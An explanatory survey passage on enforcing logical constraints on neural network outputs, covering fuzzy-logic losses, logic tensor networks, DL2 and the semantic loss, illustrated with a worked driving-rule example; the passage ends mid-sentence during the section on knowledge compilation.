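# Enforcing Known Logical Constraints on Neural Network Outputs, and What Happens When the Knowledge Is Missing

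## The constraint problem and what must be known in advance

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from examples, with knowledge that people have written in a formal language such as logic. Researchers define the field differently. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) defines it broadly, including proof-searching programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and language models that call outside software. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) uses an older and stricter definition, which covers only research that combines neural learning, in a principled way, with symbolic knowledge representation and logical reasoning.

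One family of methods fits both definitions. Someone who already knows that certain combinations of outputs cannot be right writes a logical formula that rules them out, and the method makes the network's outputs satisfy it. The formula is called a constraint, or rule. All the constraints, together with the symbols they use, make up the background knowledge.

### Right on the parts, wrong on the whole

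In a neural network with several outputs, the loss, which training is meant to reduce, is usually a sum of one error term per output. At prediction time, the system usually picks the most likely value for each output separately. Neither step checks whether the values are consistent with each other, so an image classifier can report that a picture contains a shark but no fish.

Small error rates also compound. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) uses as a reference point a handwritten-digit classifier that gets 99.5% of single digits right. If its errors are independent, it reads 16 digits without a mistake 92% of the time, 256 digits 28% of the time, and 1,024 digits less than 1% of the time. Not every mistake breaks a rule, but more of them do when the rule allows fewer combinations.

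In path planning, few combinations of outputs are valid, and a network often produces invalid ones. The same researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on terrain maps from the video game Warcraft II to mark the lowest-cost route from the top left corner to the bottom right. A route counted as valid if it was connected, stayed on the map and reached the goal. On maps of 12 by 12 tiles, the network produced a valid route 62.5% of the time and the lowest-cost one 59.7% of the time. On maps of 30 by 30, it did so 6.4% and 5.1% of the time. Nearly all the failures were invalid routes rather than valid routes with a higher cost. A route with one tile missing is useless even if all the other tiles are right, and so is a recommended set of medicines that includes two that must not be taken together.

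### Formulas, assignments and a driving example

A Boolean variable is a symbol that is either true or false. A formula combines these variables with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (⇔). An assignment chooses true or false for every variable. A satisfying assignment makes the formula true; any other assignment violates it. One formula entails another when every assignment that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

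Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate these ideas with a simplified driving task. A network receives a picture from a car's dashboard camera and estimates a probability of 0.2 that it shows a pedestrian and 0.9 that it shows a red light. The rule is that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light:

stop ⇔ (pedestrian ∨ red light)

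Suppose the network also has a separate output for the action, which gives "stop" a probability of 0.3. The three variables have eight possible assignments, and the rule permits four of them.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | satisfied |
| false | false | true | violated |
| false | true | false | violated |
| false | true | true | satisfied |
| true | false | false | violated |
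| true | false | true | satisfied |
| true | true | false | violated |
| true | true | true | satisfied |

Taking the likelier value of each output gives no pedestrian, a red light, and no stop, which is the third row and violates the rule. The violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. Changing "stop" to true or "red light" to false would satisfy the rule. The only reason to prefer the first change is that the network is less confident about "stop", since 0.3 is closer to one half than 0.9 is.

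Given the rule, a red light entails that the car stops, and not stopping entails that there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light. Stopping entails only that at least one of the two is present.

De Smet and De Raedt propose a formal definition of neurosymbolic inference that has the same parts. A logic function gives each assignment a value, which in the Boolean case is one if the assignment satisfies the formula and zero otherwise. A belief function gives the weight the network puts on that assignment. Inference multiplies the two and sums the products over all assignments (or integrates, where variables are continuous). When the weights are probabilities, the total is the probability that the formula holds.

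### Two uses of the same rule

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, distinguish two ways to use a logical formula. In the first, the training data contain the correct value of every output the formula mentions, and the formula only narrows the choice of predictions. Video annotation is an example. People have labelled the cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in each frame, and one of the rules is that a traffic light cannot walk towards anything. The labels already obey this rule, so it helps most where labels are scarce or where a single violation would have serious consequences.

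In the other use, called distant supervision, the data contain only a final answer, the label, and the formula ties that label to intermediate symbols, the concepts, which nobody has annotated. The usual example is a network that learns to read handwritten digits from pairs labelled only with their sum. In the driving task, the network would train on camera pictures labelled only with whether the car should stop. A picture labelled "go" settles both concepts, because the rule then excludes both pedestrians and red lights. A picture labelled "stop" could contain a pedestrian, a red light, or both. Marconato and colleagues give a practical reason for using distant supervision, since annotating every concept can be expensive.

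Success is harder to judge when the concepts are hidden than when the outputs are labelled and a test set can directly expose a wrong value. A network can mistake pedestrians for red lights throughout, yet still get every "stop" right and satisfy the rule on every picture. Researchers call this failure a reasoning shortcut.

### Soft and hard enforcement

Soft enforcement adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as the outputs depart from the rule. The main varieties are fuzzy losses and the semantic loss. In the simplest designs the rule is not used after training, so the network runs as fast as it would have without it. But training balances the penalty against the other error terms, and *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) points out that minimising such a loss does not guarantee that the constraints will be fully satisfied. Marconato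 and colleagues note that even a network with a semantic loss of exactly zero on its training data may break the rule on new inputs.

Hard enforcement means building the system so that its final output cannot violate the constraint, whatever the network inside it computes. Konathala and colleagues call a model compliant if, for every possible input, the most likely values of its outputs together satisfy the constraints. A proof about the system's construction can establish compliance, but finding no violations on a test set cannot, because the test set does not cover every possible input.

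CASPER is a final layer that replaces forbidden outputs with permitted ones. The route-finding experiment separates the effect of training with this layer from the effect of using it to enforce constraints. Adding the layer to a network trained without it made every route on the 12-by-12 maps valid. A network trained with the layer produced only 60.5% valid routes once the layer was removed, slightly fewer than a network that never had the layer.

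A valid output can still be wrong. On the 30-by-30 maps, the complete CASPER system produced a valid route every time but found the optimal route 12.1% of the time. Similarly, a system that always answers "no pedestrian, no red light, go" never violates the driving rule, even when those answers are wrong. Hard enforcement therefore prevents constraint violations, but accuracy still depends on the network.

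Chiatti and colleagues place these options on a longer scale of assurances. Networks trained without any stated requirements are at one end, and someone must check them from outside. Soft and hard constraints are in the middle, and networks with the requirements built into their architecture are at the other end.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Wang, Yang and Wu (2022), in *Towards Data- and Knowledge-Driven AI*, trace the combination of logic and networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts represented "and", "or" and "not" as simple threshold units, and they date the organised field from the 1990s. Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) introduced KBANN, short for knowledge-based artificial neural network, in *Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories by Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, describes the method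 more fully. KBANN turns an expert's rules into a network by making facts input units, intermediate conclusions hidden units and final conclusions output units, with weights chosen so that the network at first classifies exactly as the rules do. It then adds connections that the rules do not mention and adjusts the network by ordinary training on examples. On two DNA-analysis problems, the trained networks generalised better than methods that learned from examples alone, and KBANN could benefit even from rules containing a good deal of misinformation. However, because training could overwrite the rules, the finished network was not guaranteed to obey them. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, add that early systems mostly used rules leading from input features to a class, probably because many such rules were available from hand-built classifiers.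 More recent work concentrates on relations among the outputs.

Research on language processing kept the rules outside the learned model. *Structured learning with constrained conditional models* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2012) describes a model that gives each candidate answer a learned score, subtracts a penalty for each constraint in proportion to how badly the answer violates it, and picks the answer with the highest result. An infinite penalty makes a constraint hard, and a finite one makes it soft. These penalties apply at prediction time, whereas later neural methods usually apply them only during training. About ten constraints sufficed in the 2012 paper's experiments, and a designer could add them to a trained model without retraining. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) put constraints on hidden variables and required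 them to hold only in expectation, meaning on average over the model's own uncertainty. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) brought this principle to deep networks as rule distillation. Each training step computes a "teacher", a version of the network's predictions that stays close to the original while fitting the rules better, and trains the network to match both the teacher and the true labels. One rule for classifying sentiment was that the sentiment of a sentence of the form "A but B" should follow that of B. The trained network can run even where the rules can't be evaluated, although the teacher generally predicted better.

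### What someone must supply first

All these methods require a person to make some decisions in advance, the most basic of which is the choice of symbols. Marconato and colleagues extend the driving task with an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. Nobody can write that exception using only the symbols "pedestrian", "red light" and "stop", because it also needs a symbol for "emergency", which no amount of training on the old rule will add.

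Each symbol also needs a network output that stands for it, and naming the symbol in the formula does not create this link. In a task that adds two digits, a programmer might define ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, but the network might use the first ten for the right digit and still produce correct sums. Annotations fix the correspondence where they exist. Distant supervision provides none, and the rule may be too symmetrical to fix the correspondence.

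Some rules also require the input to be divided into objects in advance. "A pedestrian is visible" can describe a whole camera image, but a rule about the pedestrian nearest the car can be applied only once the pedestrians have been told apart. Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, observe that the digit-addition task normally gives the network two separate images, so it must learn what each digit is but not where the digits are or how many there are. Their system, DeepObjectLog, learns to pick out the objects from labels on whole images, but it still needs the rules and an upper limit on the number of objects.

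Finally, the formula itself must be correct. Buleshnyi and colleagues use a solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments, to confirm that a constraint leaves at least one permitted output for every input, but no solver can check whether the constraint is true of the world. The driving rule, for example, requires the car to stop for any visible pedestrian, even one walking along the far pavement. Under hard enforcement, the system would then have to stop the car or report that no pedestrian is there. Towell and Shavlik judged complete and correct rules extremely difficult, if not impossible, to obtain for most real tasks. Three decades later, *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) still lists its reliance on the quality of hand-entered formulas as a limitation.

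Without a formula, the added machinery has no constraint to enforce. Chang and colleagues state that a constrained conditional model without constraints is an ordinary linear model, and Colamonaco and colleagues write that without rules, their system reduces to a purely neural one.

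## Turning logical formulas into fuzzy losses

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight (together, these slopes are the gradient) and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent can't use a Boolean formula directly, because the formula's value jumps from false to true with no slope in between. Fuzzy relaxation replaces true and false with numbers from 0 to 1, and each connective with an arithmetic operation, so the formula's value changes gradually as the network's outputs change. The loss measures how far that value falls short of 1. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "differentiable logic" for any language of formulas that comes with a translation into loss functions.

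### Arithmetic for the connectives

In the common fuzzy logics, "not a" becomes 1 − a and "and" becomes a t-norm (short for triangular norm), of which there are three standard families. *Refining neural network predictions using background knowledge* (Daniele, van Krieken and colleagues, 2022) defines a t-norm T as a function of two numbers whose result doesn't depend on their order or grouping, never falls when an input rises, and equals the other input when one input is 1. "Or" becomes the t-norm's dual, the t-conorm 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). "If a then b" usually becomes "not a, or b".

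| Logic | a ∧ b | a ∨ b | a → b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) |

All three agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but they differ in between. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.3, "and" gives 0.3, 0.27 and 0.2 respectively. Some fuzzy logics use another kind of implication, the residuated implication, which is fully true whenever the premise's value is no higher than the conclusion's.

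### Logic tensor networks

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, built one of the main systems of this kind. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, gave the fuller version, and *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) still uses its quantifier formulas. The rules are in first-order logic, which adds three things to the Boolean variables of the driving example: predicates, which are properties or relations of objects; variables that range over objects; and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). If x ranges over dashboard pictures, the driving rule becomes

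∀x: Stop(x) ⇔ (Pedestrian(x) ∨ RedLight(x))

The system first turns every object into a list of numbers. For a picture these are its pixels, and for an object without measured features they can be numbers that training itself adjusts. Each predicate is a neural network that takes such a list and returns a truth value from 0 to 1. The connectives then combine these values picture by picture, using the product row of the table above. (Badreddine and colleagues shift the inputs by a tiny amount, because at a few extreme values the slopes vanish or become enormous.)

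A quantifier has to merge the values a₁, …, aₙ from n pictures into one. Logic tensor networks use generalised means with an exponent p of at least 1:

∃: ((a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

∀: 1 − (((1 − a₁)ᵖ + (1 − a₂)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, both are the ordinary average. As p grows, "exists" approaches the largest value and "for all" approaches the smallest. Suppose the driving rule has the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three pictures. Their average is 0.7, while "for all" gives 0.59 at p = 2 and 0.42 at p = 6. A larger p therefore gives a single exception more weight. In an example about a group of friends, Badreddine and colleagues used p = 6 for the rule that friendship is mutual, and p = 2 for looser rules, such as that friends of smokers smoke.

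Finally, the system combines the values of all the rules into one number, the overall satisfaction, usually with the "for all" formula again. The loss is one minus that number. The system also treats labels as formulas, so labelling a picture "stop" adds the fact Stop(x) to the list. Rules can also replace labels. In a task that sorts 200 crabs by colour and sex, the researchers supplied only positive examples of each class and used two rules in place of negative examples: no crab is both blue and orange, and none is both male and female.

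The 2016 version accepted only clauses, which are sets of possibly negated statements joined by "or". Each clause came with an interval of acceptable truth values, and the loss was the distance between the clause's truth value and that interval.

### What the digit rule added

Badreddine and colleagues tested the system on the digit-addition task, with labels only for the sums. The rule is that for every pair of images x and y with sum n, there are digits d₁ and d₂ that add up to n, such that x shows d₁ and y shows d₂. If the sum is 3, only the combinations 0 and 3, 1 and 2, and their reverses can receive gradient. They compared the system with an ordinary network that classified image pairs directly by sum, and with the published results of DeepProbLog, which attaches neural networks to a probabilistic logic program. The table gives the percentage of correct sums on test images.

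| Task and number of training examples | Network without rules | Logic tensor network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 | 95.95 | 98.04 | 97.20 |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 | 70.59 | 93.49 | 92.18 |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 | 47.19 | 95.37 | 95.16 |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 | 2.07 | 88.21 | 87.21 |

The rule helped most when examples were scarce. Two-digit addition has 199 possible sums, so 1,500 examples give the ordinary network fewer than eight per sum on average. A network given the rule only has to distinguish ten digits.

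These averages cover the ten best of 15 runs for both the logic tensor network and the ordinary network, because about one in five logic tensor network runs got stuck near its starting point. In the two-digit task, keeping the exponent for "exists" at 2 throughout gave poor results, because a high exponent favours whichever digits an untrained network happens to score highest. Starting at 1, which treats all candidate digits alike, and gradually raising the exponent to 6 was the most promising choice.

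### DL2: penalties from comparisons

Many requirements on neural networks compare numbers. A robustness requirement, for example, may require that a small change to an image not move any output by more than a set amount. Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019) designed DL2 for rules like this, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes comparisons as the core of DL2. DL2 turns "a ≤ b" into the penalty max(a − b, 0), which is zero when the comparison holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. It adds the penalties of statements joined by "and" and multiplies those of statements joined by "or", so the product is zero if any alternative is satisfied. It negates a comparison by reversing it. DL2's scale runs the opposite way from fuzzy logic's, with zero meaning satisfied and no upper limit.

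Applying DL2 to the driving rule requires first restating the rule as comparisons between outputs. One way is to require that "stop" be at least as high as "pedestrian" and at least as high as "red light", and no higher than at least one of them. With outputs of 0.2 for "pedestrian", 0.9 for "red light" and 0.3 for "stop", the first comparison holds and the second fails by 0.6. The last requirement also holds, because 0.3 is below 0.9, so the total penalty is 0.6. Its gradient raises "stop" and lowers "red light" equally. When the penalty reaches zero, "stop" equals the larger of the other two outputs, so rounding all three gives a permitted assignment.

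Daniele and colleagues class DL2 among the methods that handle only equality and inequality constraints, not general symbolic knowledge. The restatement above therefore required choosing comparisons that the original formula did not specify.

### The same rule, written two ways

Fuzzy logics can handle the driving rule as it stands, but only after "if and only if" is defined in terms of the other connectives. There are two natural definitions. The first uses two implications: if the car stops, there is a pedestrian or a red light, and if there is a pedestrian or a red light, the car stops. The second uses two cases: either the car stops and there is a pedestrian or a red light, or it does not stop and there is neither. The two versions are equivalent in Boolean logic.

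Under product logic, "pedestrian or red light" has the value 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.92. If the rule is written as two implications, their values are 1 − 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.976 and 1 − 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.356, and multiplying them gives 0.347. If it is written as two cases, the value is 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.276 for both sides being true and 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056 for both being false, and joining them with "or" gives 0.317. The exact probability of the rule, if the three outputs are independent, is 0.332.

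The two results differ from the exact value by the same amount, about 0.015, in opposite directions. Product logic treats the parts of a formula as if they were independent, so it allows for both implications failing at once and both cases holding at once, although neither combination is possible.

The gradients differ more than the values do. The table shows how fast the rule's value rises or falls as each output increases.

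| Logic and form of the rule | Value | Stop | Red light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, two implications | 0.347 | +0.87 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Product, two cases | 0.317 | +0.81 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Gödel, either form | 0.3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Both product versions mainly raise "stop", but the version with implications lowers "red light" more than two and a half times as strongly as the other does. A designer who chose between them for readability would also unintentionally choose how strongly training reduces the network's confidence in "red light".

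Gödel logic gives 0.3 either way and changes only "stop", but it still has the problem with other formulas. The statement "there is a pedestrian or there is no pedestrian" is always true, yet Gödel logic gives it a value of max(0.2, 0.8) = 0.8. In product logic, even replacing "red light" with "red light and red light" lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.81. Badreddine and colleagues checked five common combinations of operators against the laws of classical logic, and none satisfied them all. As Giunchiglia and colleagues note, a constraint can be written in many equivalent forms, so the loss depends on a choice that has no logical meaning.

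### Where the gradient goes

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, examined the slopes of a large collection of fuzzy operators and found many of them, including some of the best known, highly unsuitable for training. One fault is a vanishing gradient, where the slope is zero over a whole range of inputs and the network learns nothing there. If "for all" is a chain of Łukasiewicz "and" operations over n values, its slope is zero unless those values average more than (n − 1)/n. For ten values drawn at random, that happens once in 10!, or about 3.6 million, draws.

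Another fault of some operators, including the Gödel operators, is that they pass the gradient to only one of their inputs. The program still computes every value, but at most one changes, and tiny differences can determine which. In the driving example, if "red light" were 0.69 instead of 0.9, Gödel logic would lower "red light" and leave "stop" unchanged. Training can also alternate between two corrections. Van Krieken and colleagues tried to satisfy (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) under Gödel logic from random starting values, and reached a solution in only 88.8% of trials. In some failed trials, the gradient raised a until it passed one half, then lowered it again.

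Another drawback of using the minimum for "for all" is that the whole correction falls on the example that satisfies the rule least. If someone has painted a raven red and the network correctly classifies it as a red raven, the loss for "all ravens are black" will train the network away from that correct answer.

The product operators do better. Multiplying the values of many examples produces numbers too small for a computer to store, but the logarithm of the product is a sum. Maximising that sum amounts to minimising cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Low values then get the largest gradients, and each example's gradient no longer depends on the others. Without the logarithm, product "and" works less well because the gradient for each input equals the other input. When both inputs are low, they get only small gradients even though the statement is clearly false.

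### Rules satisfied by a false premise

Much background knowledge takes the form "if a then b", which is true whenever a is false. Suppose the rule is "if it is a raven, then it is black", and a network classifies an object as a raven that is not black. Van Krieken and colleagues list four possible responses: conclude that the object is black after all, conclude that it is not a raven, distrust both observations, or accept an exception to the rule. All four are compatible with the formula, so the response depends on which fuzzy operator is used to translate it.

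Under product logic, the slope for raising the conclusion equals a, and the slope for lowering the premise equals 1 − b. If an object has the value 0.1 for both "raven" and "black", the gradient pushes "raven" down nine times as strongly as it pushes "black" up. Most objects are neither ravens nor black, so over a large set of pictures, training on the rule mostly lowers the network's values for "raven".

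Van Krieken and colleagues point out that this is often the right correction, because something that is not black usually isn't a raven. The danger is that the rule doesn't limit this correction, so a network can satisfy the rule perfectly by never reporting a raven. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls such trivial solutions constraint satisfaction shortcuts and describes them as a particular problem where labels are few and the rules supply most of the supervision.

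Changing the implication can replace one bias with another. The residuated Gödel implication never lowers the premise. If "raven" is 0.1 and "black" is 0, it raises "black", although the network is fairly sure that neither applies. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) concludes that the residuated Gödel, Goguen and Yager implications will not work well with gradient-based training. The Łukasiewicz implication corrects premise and conclusion equally, which amounts to distrusting both observations. Van Krieken and colleagues proposed sigmoidal implications, a new family, to counter the imbalance between premise and conclusion. In their experiments on recognising digits with few labels, the largest improvements came from combinations of operators that do not obey the usual laws of logic.

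When the premise is already known, the designer can remove it from the implication. Badreddine and colleagues do this with guarded quantifiers, which apply a rule only to the objects that meet a condition. In their example, the conclusion has the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 on three objects, and only the second and third meet the condition. Written as an implication and averaged, the rule scores 0.833, because the first object counts as fully satisfying it. The guarded version averages only 0.7 and 0.8, so it scores 0.75 and sends no gradient to the first object. But the guard must be a yes-or-no condition whose answer is known in advance, so it can't be a premise that the network has to predict, such as "there is a pedestrian".

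More generally, a loss rewards satisfying a formula regardless of how it is satisfied. This also affects "or". When Badreddine and colleagues trained two values, both starting at zero, to satisfy A ∨ B, all ten runs made both A and B true, although either would have been enough. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* addresses this problem by attaching a variable, called a dual variable, to each connective to encode how the constraint is satisfied. It also expresses the constraint as a loss over probability distributions, so that it combines properly with the network's original loss. In the paper's experiments, the method improved both constraint satisfaction and performance on new data.

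### Comparisons between logics

Researchers have begun to compare these translations. Ślusarz and colleagues created a language that lets users write a requirement once and translate it into a loss under several logics. The 2026 work on dependent type theory compares fuzzy logics with DL2 and other alternatives that came out of machine learning. It finds that fuzzy logics have the best-understood algebra, because of their long history, and are the only ones with an account of what counts as a proof.

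Experiments have not clearly shown which logic works best. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, tested several logics on tasks with weak supervision, and their results broadly matched earlier reports. They also found that these methods add a setting that is hard to tune and strongly affects performance, so a ranking may partly reflect how carefully each logic was tuned. Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification*, summarise a 2025 study by Flinkow and others as showing that differentiable logics can satisfy constraints almost perfectly but may make predictions less accurate.

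Kilicdere and colleagues' own system largely avoided that loss. They trained image classifiers to give both a specific label, such as "maple", and a general one, such as "tree", with a t-norm penalty for labels that do not fit together. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, accuracy on the specific labels stayed at about 86%, level with the unconstrained baseline, and consistency scores were between 0.974 and 0.979 out of 1. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy rose from 79.0% to as much as 85.1%, with consistency above 0.99. The system also changed how the network represents uncertainty, so these results cannot be attributed to the fuzzy penalty alone.

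### The case for fuzzy methods

A fuzzy loss's main advantage is that it takes little computation. The program evaluates each connective once, working from the parts of a formula up to the whole. DeepProbLog computes exact probabilities, so it must first compile its rules into circuits, which takes a lot of computation but speeds up later steps. In the digit experiment, the logic tensor network took 3.44 milliseconds to process a test batch of 32 one-digit examples, compared with 1.45 for the ordinary network. Badreddine and colleagues argue that this efficiency lets their system use full first-order logic, including functions such as "the father of x", which DeepProbLog's language leaves out.

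First-order rules can require a lot of computation, since a rule about every pair of objects has a million cases when there are a thousand objects. The program can sample some of the cases at each training step, but van Krieken and colleagues warn that the formula's truth value then varies from one sample to the next.

Fuzzy losses can also handle rules that conflict with the data. The example about friends describes 14 people and includes the rule that everyone who smokes has cancer, but also the fact that one of them smokes and does not have cancer. No Boolean assignment can satisfy both, so a method that requires strict satisfaction has no solution. The logic tensor network learned a compromise that only partly satisfied the rule that smoking spreads between friends, which conflicted with many of the facts. It also slightly altered some of the facts it had been given about smoking and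 cancer.

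## Semantic loss and how it is computed

Unlike a fuzzy loss, the semantic loss stays the same when someone rewrites a rule in an equivalent form, because it depends only on which assignments satisfy the formula. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced it for Boolean formulas. They treat each output of the network as the probability that one variable is true, and the variables as independent of one another for any given input. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that values drawn in this way satisfy the rule. For a formula α and outputs p₁, …, pₙ, it is

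L(α, p) = −log Σₓ ( ∏ pᵢ × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) )

The sum runs over every satisfying assignment x. The first product covers the variables that are true in x, and the second covers those that are false. The definition determines the loss only up to a constant multiple.

With the outputs from the driving example (0.2 for "pedestrian", 0.9 for "red light" and 0.3 for "stop"), the four satisfying assignments have these probabilities.

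| Satisfying assignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| no pedestrian, no red light, go | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.056 |
| no pedestrian, red light, stop | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.216 |
| pedestrian, no red light, stop | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006 |
| pedestrian, red light, stop | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054 |

The total is 0.332, and the loss is its negative natural logarithm, 1.10. The slopes of the total are +0.84 for "stop", −0.32 for "red light" and −0.04 for "pedestrian", exactly halfway between those of the two product-logic versions. If training raised "stop" to 0.9 and left the other outputs unchanged, the probability that the rule holds would be 0.836 and the loss would be 0.18.

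During training, the program multiplies this loss by a weight that the designer chooses and adds it to the ordinary loss.

### What the axioms require

Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of axioms and proved that only this function and its constant multiples satisfy them all.

The axiom of monotonicity requires a formula's loss to be at least as large as the loss of any formula it entails. For example, "there is a red light and the car stops" entails the driving rule. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so its loss is 1.31, which is above the rule's loss of 1.10. Equivalent formulas entail each other, so their losses must be equal. The driving rule therefore has a loss of 1.10 whether it is written as two implications or as two cases. "There is a pedestrian or there is no pedestrian", to which Gödel logic gave a value of only 0.8, has a loss of zero.

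Under the identity axiom, if a formula fixes every variable and the outputs are exactly the zeros and ones it specifies, the loss is zero. Together with monotonicity, this means that any outputs of exactly 0 or 1 that satisfy a formula have zero loss, even if other assignments also satisfy it.

Another axiom requires the loss for a single variable to be proportional to −log p and the loss for its negation to be proportional to −log(1 − p). These expressions are the cross-entropy for the corresponding labels, so a label is a special case of a rule.

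The proof also needs two axioms about combining formulas. The first is that when two formulas share no variables, the loss for requiring both is the sum of their losses. The second is that when two formulas cannot both be true, the probabilities corresponding to their losses add up to the probability that one or the other is true. Together, these axioms nearly state the laws of probability for independent outputs. Someone who doubts that the outputs are independent has no reason to accept the first axiom, so the uniqueness proof doesn't show whether independence is a good assumption.

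### The experiments of 2018

Xu and colleagues first tested the loss on images with few labels, using the rule that exactly one class applies to each image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they kept 100 labels and used the remaining training images without labels. A network trained only on the labelled images classified 78.5% of test images correctly, and adding the semantic loss raised this to 98.4%. With 1,000 labels, the figures were 94.3% and 98.8%. With all the labels, the semantic loss made almost no difference (99.34% and 99.36%), because a network that fits every label already picks one digit for each training image, which leaves the semantic loss close to zero.

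This weak rule helps even though it doesn't favour any class, because its loss is lowest when one output is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. That pushes the network towards a confident decision on every unlabelled image. A simpler penalty, which rewards confidence without using a formula, reached 96.3% with 100 labels and 98.3% with 1,000. Most of the 20-point gain therefore came from making the network confident on unlabelled images, and the semantic loss added about two points to that.

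Results on other image sets were similar. With 100 labels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%. Ladder networks, then a leading method for learning from few labels, reached 81.5% on this set but did slightly better than semantic loss on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 81.8% in a single run with 4,000 labels.

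Xu and colleagues also tried expressing the rule in Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic. One way of writing it always had a value of 1, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network a useful training signal. For example, three classes might have outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 1, so Łukasiewicz logic already counts "at least one class applies" as fully true. No two of them add up to more than 1, so it also counts "no two classes apply" as fully true.

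The other experiments used rules that few combinations of outputs satisfy, and the training data included the complete answer for every example. In one task, a small neural network received a 4-by-4 grid with about a third of its connections removed and marked the connections on the shortest path between two points. The rule required the marked connections to form a valid path between those points. There were 1,600 examples. In the other task, the network received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and predicted how that person ranked four more. The rule required the output to be a complete ranking, and the data came from 5,000 people. The table shows percentages on test examples.

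| Task and training | Single outputs correct | Whole output valid | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths, ordinary loss | 85.9 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Grid paths, with semantic loss | 83.1 | 69.9 | 28.5 |
| Sushi rankings, ordinary loss | 75.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Sushi rankings, with semantic loss | 72.4 | 55.3 | 13.6 |

Accuracy on individual output variables fell by about three points in both tasks, because the semantic loss competes with the ordinary one, but the network produced far more outputs that were correct as a whole. Three in ten paths and almost half of the rankings were still invalid. Validity also rose more than correctness did. The ordinary network produced few valid paths, but about 80% of them were correct, compared with 41% after training with the semantic loss. Xu and colleagues chose simple networks to show the effect of the loss rather than to set records.

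### Why the sum is hard to compute

Adding up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments is called weighted model counting (logicians call a satisfying assignment a "model"). The driving rule has only eight assignments to check, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰. Many practical rules also have too many satisfying assignments to list. Sudoku, for instance, has about 6.67 × 10²¹ valid grids.

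Some formulas allow a method that avoids listing the assignments one by one, but probably not all do. Suppose that all n outputs of a network are 0.5. Every assignment then has probability 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the total probability of the satisfying assignments by 2ⁿ gives the number of them. A program that could compute the semantic loss quickly for every formula could therefore count the solutions of every formula quickly. Counting solutions is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"), meaning that it is at least as hard as any problem in a large class of counting problems. Even deciding whether a formula has any solution is NP-complete, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every formula.

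### Compiling the rule into a circuit

Xu and colleagues deal with this by translating the formula into a circuit before training starts, a step called knowledge compilation. Take the rule that exactly one of A, B and C is true, with outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The usual way to write it is

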